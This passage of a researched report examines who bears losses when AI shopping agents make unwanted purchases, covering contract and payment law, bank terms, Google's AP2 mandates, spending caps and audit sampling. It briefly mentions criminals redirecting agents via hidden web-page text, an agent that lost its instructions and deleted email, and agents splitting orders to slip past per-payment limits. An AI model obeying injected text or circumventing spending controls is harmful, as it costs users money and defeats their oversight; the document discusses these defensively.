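The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted similar rules in July 2024 in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can choose to enact. As UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide to the Model Law, an automated system has no will or legal personality, so a person or company must be answerable for what it does. That is normally whoever uses the system for the purpose in question, even if they did not expect the result.

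Countries can also enact Article 8, an optional exception that would prevent the shop from relying on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The user may well meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because one machine at full price is an ordinary sale. It would be easier to meet if the order were for 400 machines from a home address, and it might be easier if the user's agent had told the shop's agent that it was looking for beans.

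### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal?

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, had to decide what a company "knows" about a deal that its software makes. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. Quoine's systems calculated that two traders might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price on offer.

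That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it could not find enough other orders to work from. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract and won. Quoine had argued that the two traders were mistaken about the price, which can make a contract void if the other side knew of the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority examined what its programmer knew, or should have known, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The defence would have worked if he had expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and had set it to profit from the mistake. The judges found that he had not, and that he had added the fallback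 price to keep the program running when orders were scarce.

The majority also refused to consider what the traders would have agreed to face to face, because the traders had chosen to trade through software without keeping a right to review each deal. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary on the case, he would have set a contract aside if a reasonable person would have found the problem obvious. A price 250 times the market rate could meet that test without any evidence about the programmer.

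The coffee buyer would probably lose under the majority's approach, because the mistake has to concern a term of the contract. The court relied on an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer believed the oats he was buying were old. A buyer who is wrong about the goods must still take them, unless the seller promised what the buyer believed. The coffee buyer's agent ordered a machine for $400 and the shop offered that machine for $400, so they agreed on the terms, and the buyer was wrong only about what their own agent would do.

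The majority's approach may also be hard to apply to AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace the price to one man's decision. No programmer decided that "restock the coffee" should lead to an espresso machine. A seller's intentions may be easier to establish. If the shop had titled its listing "coffee restock" to catch careless agents, the user could argue that it meant to exploit their mistakes.

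### Did the user authorise the payment?

Even if the contract is valid, the user's bank may have to refund a payment that the user did not authorise. In the United States, the rules depend on how the agent paid.

Regulation E limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers from a bank account, including debit card payments. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a relative borrows a card to buy coffee and also buys a machine, the consumer is fully liable.

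Unlike a relative, an AI agent is not a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation. But the user seems to lose however a court classifies the agent. If the agent is the user's tool, the user started the payment. If the AI company started the payment, it used card details that the user supplied. If no person started it, the payment does not meet the definition of unauthorised. The bank could also argue that the user benefited by receiving a $400 machine.

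*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 overview by the law firm Goodwin, calls this question largely settled between users and their banks, but that conclusion is an interpretation of rules written for people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied agency law, which governs people who act for others, to autonomous AI.

The user has a better case if a criminal is involved. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, people who are tricked into revealing their account details have not "furnished" them, so payments made with those details are unauthorised. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorised when a criminal redirects it by hiding text in a web page that an agent reads, as in the Microsoft simulation described earlier, because the criminal never obtains the card details and the agent had the user's permission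 to use them.

Regulation Z generally caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* repeats the rule about people who exceed their authority, so the coffee buyer probably can't rely on the cap. Under another comment, cardholders owe nothing if someone without authority orders goods online using only the details on the card. The coffee buyer could argue that permission to buy coffee gave no authority at all to buy a machine, but the comment on exceeded authority fits the facts better.

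Credit cards give buyers more room to dispute the goods. Goodwin explains that a cardholder can challenge a charge for something they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. They have 60 days from the statement date, according to American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*. A charge for a machine that works as described should not qualify, though Goodwin expects some customers to present regret as a problem with delivery or acceptance.

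If the buyer were a café whose agent paid by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law, would apply. It lets a bank and its customer agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An agent with the café's codes can therefore spend the café's money, and the bank does not have to check whether the café wanted the purchase.

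### What banks and card networks have added

In autumn 2026, several American banks rewrote their terms to make customers answerable for what their AI agents do. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that under JPMorgan Chase's terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, customers who give an agent access authorise everything it does. Wells Fargo's terms have treated all payments by agents as the customer's own since 24 November. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank, PNC and Citizens have made similar changes, and that customers would be at fault even if someone hacked the agent.

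Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the retailer Target also classifies purchases by agents as authorised by the customer. It adds that a bank's terms do not automatically override federal consumer law. The new terms change little for an honest mistake like the coffee machine, because the federal rules already seem to leave the customer with the loss. The terms are more likely to conflict with the federal rules when an agent is hacked, because those rules may then protect the customer.

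Card networks have concentrated on identifying agents and keeping evidence. Under Visa's rules, companies that let agents make payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records, according to Goodwin. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Visa credentials that let banks check an agent's identity and Mastercard tokens that link an agent to one customer's account and permissions. A company that follows the network's rules will probably avoid its fines, but customers can still sue the company.

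None of this settles whether an instruction to "restock the coffee" lets an agent buy a coffee machine. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate could show the bank what the shopper authorised. In November, American Express was the only card provider to protect customers against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*.

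### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK regulations based on it (the Payment Services Regulations 2017), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and proof that someone used the card is not always enough to show consent. The directive still applied in late 2026, although EU institutions had provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025.

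Neither set of rules has an express equivalent of the American rule on people who exceed their authority. But customers can bear the whole loss if they breach their card's security conditions deliberately or through gross negligence, and a bank may argue that giving an agent a password is such a breach.

Strong customer authentication makes unsupervised purchases harder in both places. Before most online payments, the bank must check two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The bank must also tie the check to the exact amount and payee. The coffee buyer would normally see the $400 on their phone before approving it, though they might approve it anyway if they were tired.

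An agent that buys without asking has to rely on an exception to strong authentication, such as the one for small payments, or on a standing permission for the shop to collect money. EU banks have a reason to be careful with these exceptions, because if a bank does not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

European payers may also get a refund for some payments they authorised. If they agreed to a card payment or direct debit without specifying the exact amount, and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected from their past spending, they can claim it back within eight weeks. Someone who usually spends $30 on coffee could argue that a $400 order placed by their agent qualifies. The bank would reply that the agent specified $400 at the checkout. The outcome depends on whether the user's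 original request or the agent's order counts as the authorisation.

Lawyers at Hogan Lovells worry that customers will exploit this kind of uncertainty. They write in *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* that a payment firm may have to refund a customer who says "my agent did it but I didn't ask them to", even if the goods arrived. They think new legislation may be needed to share the losses more fairly.

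Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, examines who should bear the loss when a criminal tricks a consumer's AI agent instead, and argues that regulation has yet to catch up. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

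### Who ends up with the loss?

For the coffee machine, the right to return goods matters more than any of these payment rules. Consumers in the EU and UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The right excludes some things an agent might buy, such as a hotel room for a particular date, and it doesn't protect a café that buys a machine for its business. American shoppers have no general federal right to return online purchases, so they depend on the shop's policy.

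If the shop refuses, the user can still claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the biggest unresolved legal risk, because liability depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. It gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user had not told the agent to allow enough time for the connection. The UNCITRAL Model Law does not cover disputes between users and providers. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an unwanted purchase.

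Few people would pursue such a claim for $400. A user who values their time at $25 an hour and has a 50% chance of winning would spend $250 worth of time on a ten-hour claim to gain $200 on average. The provider therefore has little to fear from any one mistake. But if one in 1,000 of its million users loses $400 to a mistake each month, their combined monthly losses are $400,000. A provider that had to cover those losses would have good reason to improve the agent.

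Refunding every mistake would give users less reason to set limits, and some would claim that a purchase they regretted was the agent's fault. The loss may also fall on a shop that did nothing wrong. When a card issuer refunds a customer, it can often recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, a reversal under the card network's rules, unless the shop can prove that the customer authorised the payment. Goodwin notes that large shops can pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

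Agents may also start using payment systems that have no chargebacks, so a shopper could lose the chance to dispute a purchase. In a January 2026 white paper, CBA, a trade association for American consumer banks, warned that new payment systems for agents might offer fewer consumer protections.

### Can the user insist on human review?

European laws that require human oversight of automated decisions mostly don't cover routine purchases. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override them and stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not shopping, stock ordering or paying invoices, so it doesn't cover the coffee buyer's agent. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the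 listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects. A purchase has a legal effect because it creates a contract, but Article 22 is aimed at organisations that make decisions about people, such as lenders, whereas the agent was acting for the user. Even if Article 22 applied and the agent's provider had to review the order, the provider's staff could not cancel the user's contract with the shop.

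These rights matter more when a bank's software decides against the customer. An espresso machine is an unusual purchase for someone who normally buys $30 of beans, so the bank's fraud software might block the card or freeze the account. One declined card payment is probably not significant enough for Article 22, but a frozen account that stops someone paying their rent probably is. In that case the customer can normally give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it.

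The review must be real, because a decision is still automated if a clerk confirms every block without looking at it. A bank also can't always avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender relies heavily.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations there can now automate significant decisions more freely, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention. US federal law has no general equivalent.

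Banks can sometimes limit what they tell the customer. EU and UK payment law requires a bank that blocks a card to give its reasons, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. Money-laundering rules can forbid an explanation. Article 14 of the AI Act won't fill this gap, because the credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

The review may also come too late for someone whose rent is due in a few days. A bank in the EU or UK normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment and a month to answer a request under data protection law.

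## Which controls preserve oversight without asking about everything?

People approve most requests without much thought, and the law often leaves them to pay for the mistakes that get through. Other controls, which don't depend on someone reading every request, can limit what an agent may buy before it starts, hold back an occasional risky purchase, or help people find mistakes while they can still correct them.

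### Spending caps

Suppose a household lets an agent spend up to $100 a week on groceries and checks its purchases every eight weeks. The most it can lose before noticing is

maximum unnoticed loss = weekly cap × weeks between checks = $100 × 8 = $800

This is the worst case, in which the agent spends everything on things nobody wants. If the household still receives the $80 of groceries it needs each week, the agent can misspend only $20 a week, or $160 over the eight weeks.

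The cap has to cover everything all the agents spend in a week. With a limit of $100 per order, an agent that places one order a day could spend $5,600 in eight weeks. Three agents, each with a separate $100 weekly cap, could spend a total of $2,400 in the same period.

A lower cap causes more interruptions. If the household's weekly grocery spending follows a bell curve with an average of $80 and a standard deviation of $15, a $100 cap will stop the agent about five times a year and a $110 cap about once. Raising the cap by $10 prevents three or four interruptions a year but adds $80 to the worst case.

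A spending cap does not stop a cheap but unwanted purchase, such as $12 of travel insurance. Caps also do little to restrain an agent that is working normally, since the models Shimizu and colleagues tested almost never exceeded a price limit in their instructions. A cap enforced outside the model matters more when the agent loses its instructions, as the agent that deleted a researcher's email did, or when a criminal redirects it. The cap must be able to block a payment, unlike Knight Capital's limit, which could not stop an order.

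### Fixed rules between the agent and the money

Davidovic and Tourpe propose splitting payments by agents into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent interprets the user's goal, compares products and drafts a purchase. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules check the draft against the user's permission, and the usual fraud and sanctions checks also run. In the settlement layer, the payment system moves the money exactly as instructed, and the transfer is final.

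The language model works only in the intent layer, and the authorisation rules always give the same result for the same purchase. A user can therefore know what the system will refuse to pay for, even without being able to predict what the agent will choose. But people still write the rules, so they may set a bad limit, and the software will enforce it anyway.

Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle, not as a description of all payment systems. One weakness is that the agent may get around a rule if the authorisation layer sends a rejected purchase back for revision. The agent may find a cheaper product, but it may also split one order into two. A limit on total spending, unlike a limit on each payment, prevents this.

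### How a signed mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for authorising purchases made by automated agents. Google announced it in September 2025, and its development is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in. In AP2, a checkout mandate sets out what the agent may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate sets out how much it may pay and with which card. Both mandates carry digital signatures, which show who approved them and reveal any later change.

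AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent buys something while the user is away. If the user wants two bags of coffee for at most $30, the steps are:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which list the acceptable coffees and sellers, the card and the $30 limit.
2. A separate screen shows these mandates to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The screen then signs them. The mandates include the agent's own digital key, so no other agent can use them.
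3. The agent later fills a cart, and the shop signs a list of the goods and the price.
4. The agent writes and signs two "closed" mandates for that cart. They contain a code calculated from the shop's list, so any change to the cart would break the match.
5. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and issues a substitute card number for the purchase.
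6. The shop checks the cart against the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the substitute number is for this purchase.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the user is present, they approve the finished cart directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits using a language model in the approval screen and requires all checks to run in deterministic code, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers. The specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

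The $400 espresso machine from the previous section would fail at step 5 because of its price, and at step 6 because it is not on the list. The checkout mandate can limit sellers and items, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines further limits on amounts, totals, frequency and dates. Each leaves something out:

| Limit | What it would block | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sellers | Coffee from an unknown website | Overpriced coffee from a permitted shop |
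| Items and quantities | The espresso machine, or a third bag | A listed coffee that the user has gone off |
| Amount per payment | One order for $400 | Thirteen orders for $30 |
| Total budget | The order that takes spending over the total | Small unwanted orders below the total |
| Frequency and number of payments | A second order in the same week | A delivery while the household is on holiday |
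| Dates | An order after the permission ends | An unwanted order the day before |

The rule on items is strict. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and a pair of socks. The rule rejects a cart with both pairs of shoes or one without the socks, and it would also block a product that the agent or the shop added without being asked. But it identifies products by their reference numbers, so someone has to turn a request for "good coffee" into a list of specific products. If the list has only three coffees, the agent can't buy a better fourth one, but a list of 300 protects the user much less.

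Shoppers also care about things that AP2's ready-made limits don't cover, such as whether they can return the product. Developers can add their own limits. A rule against final sales should be feasible where the shop's signed list states its returns policy, as one of AP2's samples does. A rule against products with contradictory reviews would be harder to write, because spotting contradictions takes judgement. The separate checking model that Shimizu and colleagues tested is better suited to that task.

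Under AP2, the company that holds the card sees the payment mandate but not the goods. This protects the user's privacy, but it leaves the shop, which profits from the sale, to check the items against the user's list. The signed records could expose a shop that ignored the list, but only if the user noticed the purchase and disputed it.

The agent also drafts the mandates that limit it. If it lists the espresso machine as an acceptable item and the user approves without reading, the machine will pass every later check. With AP2, users get fewer approval requests, but a careless approval can affect more than one purchase. In Yan's experiment, getting fewer requests did not make people more careful.

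AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. One sample mandate lasts an hour, but routine purchases need longer. AP2's example limits include a monthly payment that can recur 12 times and a total budget of $1,000. Someone has to keep a running total to enforce that budget. By the tenth month, the user may also have forgotten the mandate, as people forget subscriptions. So far, the case for AP2 rests on its design rather than on measurements of how many bad purchases it prevents.

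### The settings in current products

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet that both requires a security check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent. Each approval records what the user allowed the agent to buy, but it doesn't prove that the shop accepted the order. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that OpenAI advises customers to look for the shop's own confirmation.

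In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that OpenAI users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when to require approval. OpenAI's wallet launched in November with only the approval step. According to The Paypers, OpenAI expects to add limits on spending, product categories and time periods.

Walmart announced more flexible settings on 21 October in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Its Agent Profiles give each AI agent its own profile in the customer's Walmart account. The customer approves every purchase by default, but can let an agent buy on its own up to a limit. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Walmart may still ask for approval for purchases within the limit. The Straits Times adds that Walmart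 compared creating a profile to adding an authorised user to a credit card, and that the profiles were due within a month.

Walmart customers can see an agent's purchases separately from their own and withdraw its access at any time, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Seeing them separately makes checking easier, because reading six orders placed by an agent takes less time than finding them among 60. Walmart's returns policy also covers agents' mistakes, according to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*, so customers can undo many of the errors they find.

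A limit set at Walmart covers only purchases there, so a household whose agent also shops elsewhere needs a limit on the card or bank account to know the most it could lose. Both products are too new for there to be good evidence on how many mistakes their settings prevent.

### Which purchases are worth a question?

A system can interrupt only the purchases that justify it. Under the break-even rule for reviews, a question is worth asking when the possible loss L exceeds

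c / (p × d)

where c is now the cost of answering. If answering takes 15 seconds and the user values their time at $15 an hour, c is about six cents. If one purchase in 100 is wrong and the user catches 60% of mistakes, the agent should ask when a mistake would cost more than about $10.

L depends on reversibility as well as price. If the user can return a $40 pair of shoes for $5 of postage and trouble, L is $5, and the agent should buy them without asking. If the sale is final, L could be the full $40, and the agent should ask. Novelty affects p. If only one in 1,000 of the user's repeat orders from their usual shop is wrong, the threshold for those orders rises to about $104. Under a rule based only on price, the agent would ask about a familiar $60 grocery order but make a new $20 purchase without asking, even if the user could not return it.

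The threshold also depends on whether people read the questions. If users catch only 17% of mistakes, as the least tired testers in Anthropic's coding study did, the agent should ask only when a mistake would cost more than about $37, because the user will probably approve the mistake anyway.

AP2 also lets the other side of the transaction interrupt a purchase. If a shop can't tell whether a cart meets the user's conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to confirm, and the company that holds the card can do the same. The shop may know that a product is an unusual size or that buyers confuse it with a similarly named one, but it has little reason to ask if it wants the sale.

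### Delays and emergency stops

Sometimes the best response to an unusual payment is to delay it. A delay of a few hours or days gives people time to judge the payment and cancel it before it becomes irreversible. Since October 2024, banks in Britain with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual.

Delaying a payment can help only if someone checks it before the delay ends. In the Citibank case, a routine comparison of accounts exposed the $894 million mistake the next morning. If the bank had held unusually large payments for a day and included them in that comparison, it could have caught the mistake before the money left.

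Delaying a correct payment costs money. At 5% interest, holding $894 million for a day costs the recipients about $122,000. If each mistake puts $500 million at risk, the delay is worthwhile as long as it catches at least one mistake in about every 4,000 such payments. For a shopper, a delay can defeat the purpose of using an agent. One task AP2 is meant to handle is buying two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The tickets might sell out in ten minutes, so the user has to set the conditions beforehand.

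For failures that spread quickly, Davidovic and Tourpe recommend kill switches, which stop an agent or a payment flow before the money moves. They warn that a single central switch could fail or let an attacker halt everyone's payments. They suggest placing several switches in different parts of the payment system, setting clear rules about who may use them, and responding gradually instead of shutting down abruptly. A bank might first block an agent's new payees, then lower its limit, and disconnect it only if the errors continue. A household can similarly stop an agent by deleting its Walmart profile, which prevents the next purchase but doesn't recover money already spent.

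### Alerts, reminders and the right to cancel

Once a mistaken purchase has gone through, the user has to notice it. Research on British bank customers suggests that the timing of information matters. Hunt, Kelly and Garavito (2015), in *Message Received?*, found that annual summaries had no effect on overdraft charges. In *Sending Out an SMS* (2025), Grubb, Kelly and colleagues report large field experiments in which banks automatically enrolled customers in text alerts, which reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17 to 19%. The alerts arrived while customers could still move money into the account, whereas the annual summaries described charges they had already paid.

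An alert about an agent's purchase should therefore arrive before the shop sends the goods. But unlike an overdraft charge, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, most of an agent's purchases need no response, so people would probably soon ignore an alert about each one. Sending immediate alerts only for unusual purchases and listing the rest weekly would demand less attention.

Renewal reminders address a different problem, which is that people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want. In Einav and colleagues' model, someone who has lost interest in a service pays for another 4.6 months on average. If a reminder raised the monthly chance of thinking about cancelling from 0.18 to 0.5, the average would fall to one month, saving about $36 on a $10-a-month subscription. The 0.5 is illustrative, and an email reminder is easier to ignore than the card replacements Einav and colleagues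 studied.

A cooling-off period gives buyers time to change their minds, but they seldom use it. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses that had to offer one and found that customers rarely cancelled. Perhaps most were happy with their purchases, or perhaps they forgot. A buyer whose automated agent made the decision is even less likely to reconsider it. When the agent buys goods, their delivery reminds the buyer of the purchase, and in the EU and UK the 14-day period normally starts then. For a service, the period usually starts when the agent makes the contract, and the buyer may get no visible reminder.

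When the household checks its agent's purchases only every eight weeks, the 14-day return period has already passed for most of them. If it checks every two weeks instead, the most it can lose without noticing falls from $800 to $200, and it can still return most of the goods.

### How many transactions should a firm audit?

A firm that pays thousands of invoices can check a random sample. If a share p of transactions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error when 1% of transactions are wrong, the firm needs

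0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 transactions. At $4 a check, this costs about $1,200, whether the firm pays 20,000 invoices a year or two million. If the sample contains no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its invoices are wrong.

This assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If she catches 60%, the firm needs to sample 498 transactions for the same chance of finding an error. The firm can measure her catch rate by planting a few errors, as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers.

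Random samples are good at revealing common errors, such as a wrong price that affects every invoice from one supplier, but they are likely to miss a rare, expensive one. If a single invoice among 10,000 is wrong by $50,000, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. Auditors often sample dollars instead of invoices for this reason, which makes a $6,000 invoice 60 times as likely to be chosen as a $100 one. A firm can also check every payment above a certain amount.

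The reviewer, like the manager faced with a wrong stock record, needs evidence the software didn't use. She has to count the boxes or ask the shop manager whether anyone wanted them. A sample of payments contains only transactions that took place, so she can't use it to find orders the system should have placed but didn't.

Random sampling suits households less well. A family with 500 transactions a year, five of them wrong, would have to check 225 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Skimming the whole list for unfamiliar sellers and unusual amounts would work better, although it would miss the usual washing powder bought at a slightly higher price.

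## Does handing over many small decisions weaken people's control over their lives and over markets?

Caps and audits limit how much money a household can lose to a bad agent, but they can't detect whether it loses anything by relying on a good one. Suppose an agent buys a family's food for ten years, never overspends, and orders nothing that anyone sends back. Each purchase matters little, but at $100 a week they add up to $52,000, and together they determine what the children grow up eating and help determine which local shops stay open.

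### Endorsing an arrangement without making each choice

The best argument that the family is still in charge comes from a theory of autonomy that the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed in the 1970s. People have ordinary desires, such as wanting a biscuit, and also desires about those desires, such as wanting to be someone who eats fewer biscuits. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on ordinary desires and either accept them or try to change them. On this view, people can be autonomous while making very few choices, as long as they endorse the arrangement they live under. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who gave up his freedom to choose for a while by ordering his crew to tie him to the mast, and so heard the Sirens, as he wanted, without steering onto the rocks.

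Delegating spending decisions can help people do what they want on reflection. Someone who means to save but spends whatever is in the account can set up a transfer to savings on payday. An agent told not to buy crisps will follow that instruction even when its user is tired after a long day. Deciding each time would defeat what these people want on reflection.

Many of the choices people hand over also already involved little judgement. A shopper who takes the usual washing powder off the shelf without looking has almost no judgement to lose by delegating the choice. Wealthy households have long employed housekeepers to do the shopping, and few people would say that this gave the housekeepers control over their employers' lives.

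But the argument holds only if the family understands the arrangement well enough to endorse it and can change it. A mandate that anyone in the family can cancel from a phone seems to meet both conditions.

### What people learn by choosing

The opposing argument is that people form their preferences partly by choosing. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise judgement only when they make a choice, and that judgement, like muscle, grows stronger with use. A family that hasn't chosen its food for ten years can still approve of what arrives, but has little to compare it with.

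Psychologists have tested whether choosing changes what people like. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as toasters, let each of them choose one of two as a gift, and asked for new ratings. The women then rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this could happen even if choosing changed nothing, because a choice also reveals preferences that the first ratings missed. The same year, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem by having people choose between holiday destinations that they believed were flashing past too quickly to see, although none were shown. Their ratings rose for the destinations they thought they had picked, but not for those a computer had picked for them.

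Choosing seems to shape preferences, but the family may not be worse off without this effect. People who chose a holiday blind had learned nothing about it, and a family with no attachment to a brand may find it easier to switch. The larger loss is probably that the family discovers fewer new products. A shopper who picks up an unfamiliar cheese because it was next to the usual one may find that they prefer it. An agent that learns only from past orders will keep buying the usual cheese, and its records will make it look as if the family likes nothing else. The family could tell the agent to try something new each month, but someone would have to think of doing so.

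People also forget options they don't use. In the subscription model described earlier, subscribers thought about cancelling only once every five or six months, and the right to change an arrangement is worth little in between. Leaving also becomes more expensive as the agent learns more. Suppose a family would have to spend three hours teaching a new agent before it knew their tastes as well as the old one. If they value their time at $15 an hour, switching costs $45, so a family that looks one year ahead will stay even if the old agent costs up to $3.75 a month more than a rival. Most of this switching cost would disappear if the family could take its purchase history to the rival.

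Other people's choices can remove an option. Massachusetts took the toll booths off its Turnpike in 2016, so drivers who prefer to pay cash at a barrier no longer can. Every driver who had switched to electronic payment may have endorsed that arrangement for themselves. Similarly, if most of a town orders through agents that favour large warehouses, the Saturday market may close, and people who enjoyed choosing cheese there will lose it too. A theory that considers one person at a time does not account for this kind of loss.

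The first argument is stronger for one household buying washing powder, because the household loses little and can start choosing again next week. The second gets stronger as an agent takes over more kinds of purchase for more years, and as more neighbours do the same.

### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). Each person read descriptions of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was, supposing an AI system could do the task completely, "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

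People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers, a lot of it in 26%, a moderate amount in 26%, a little in 18% and none in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.09 for running a household, 2.07 for personal finance and 1.51 for emotional support. People were divided on personal finance, wanting AI to do the entire task in 17% of answers and none of it in 19%.

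Survey respondents also rated how worried they would be that full automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Those who worried more wanted less automation, which fits the argument that choosing has value in itself. But the link was weak: one more point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.08 points less automation, while one more point of trust in the agent was associated with wanting 0.47 points more.

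Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say on important decisions. Their evidence that people want this final say is thin. When people who wanted some help from AI described how it should do the task, only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, since the question didn't mention it.

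The respondents had all used AI before, and 62% viewed it positively, so they were probably keener on it than the general public. The household tasks, such as finding recipes and adjusting the heating, did not include shopping.

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, which sells login and identity software, that asked consumers how likely they would be to let an AI agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. Thirty-one per cent said very or rather likely and 67% said unlikely, including 41% who said they wouldn't do it at all. Among early adopters, 62% said they would let an agent do this. In the Accenture survey mentioned earlier, only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

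The difference between 31% and one in ten may come from the wording of the questions, since answering "rather likely" is not a commitment. Answers also depend on the details of the purchase. When Shimizu and colleagues described a suitable product with good reviews and free returns, 41% of answers allowed an automatic purchase. The companies also have a commercial interest in the results, because Okta can sell more identity checks if retailers believe shoppers are nervous, and Accenture, a consultancy, can sell more advice if retailers believe shoppers are nearly ready.

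People's actions differ from what they say. By the Salesforce estimate given earlier, only about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to buy something by late 2026, and TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* notes that people mostly use agents for research and then decide for themselves. This is partly because few of the products on sale would buy without approval. But in Yan's experiment, people who had told the assistant to ask first then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. They may have cared more about being able to refuse than about doing the checking.

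### Does an economy still serve people who no longer decide?

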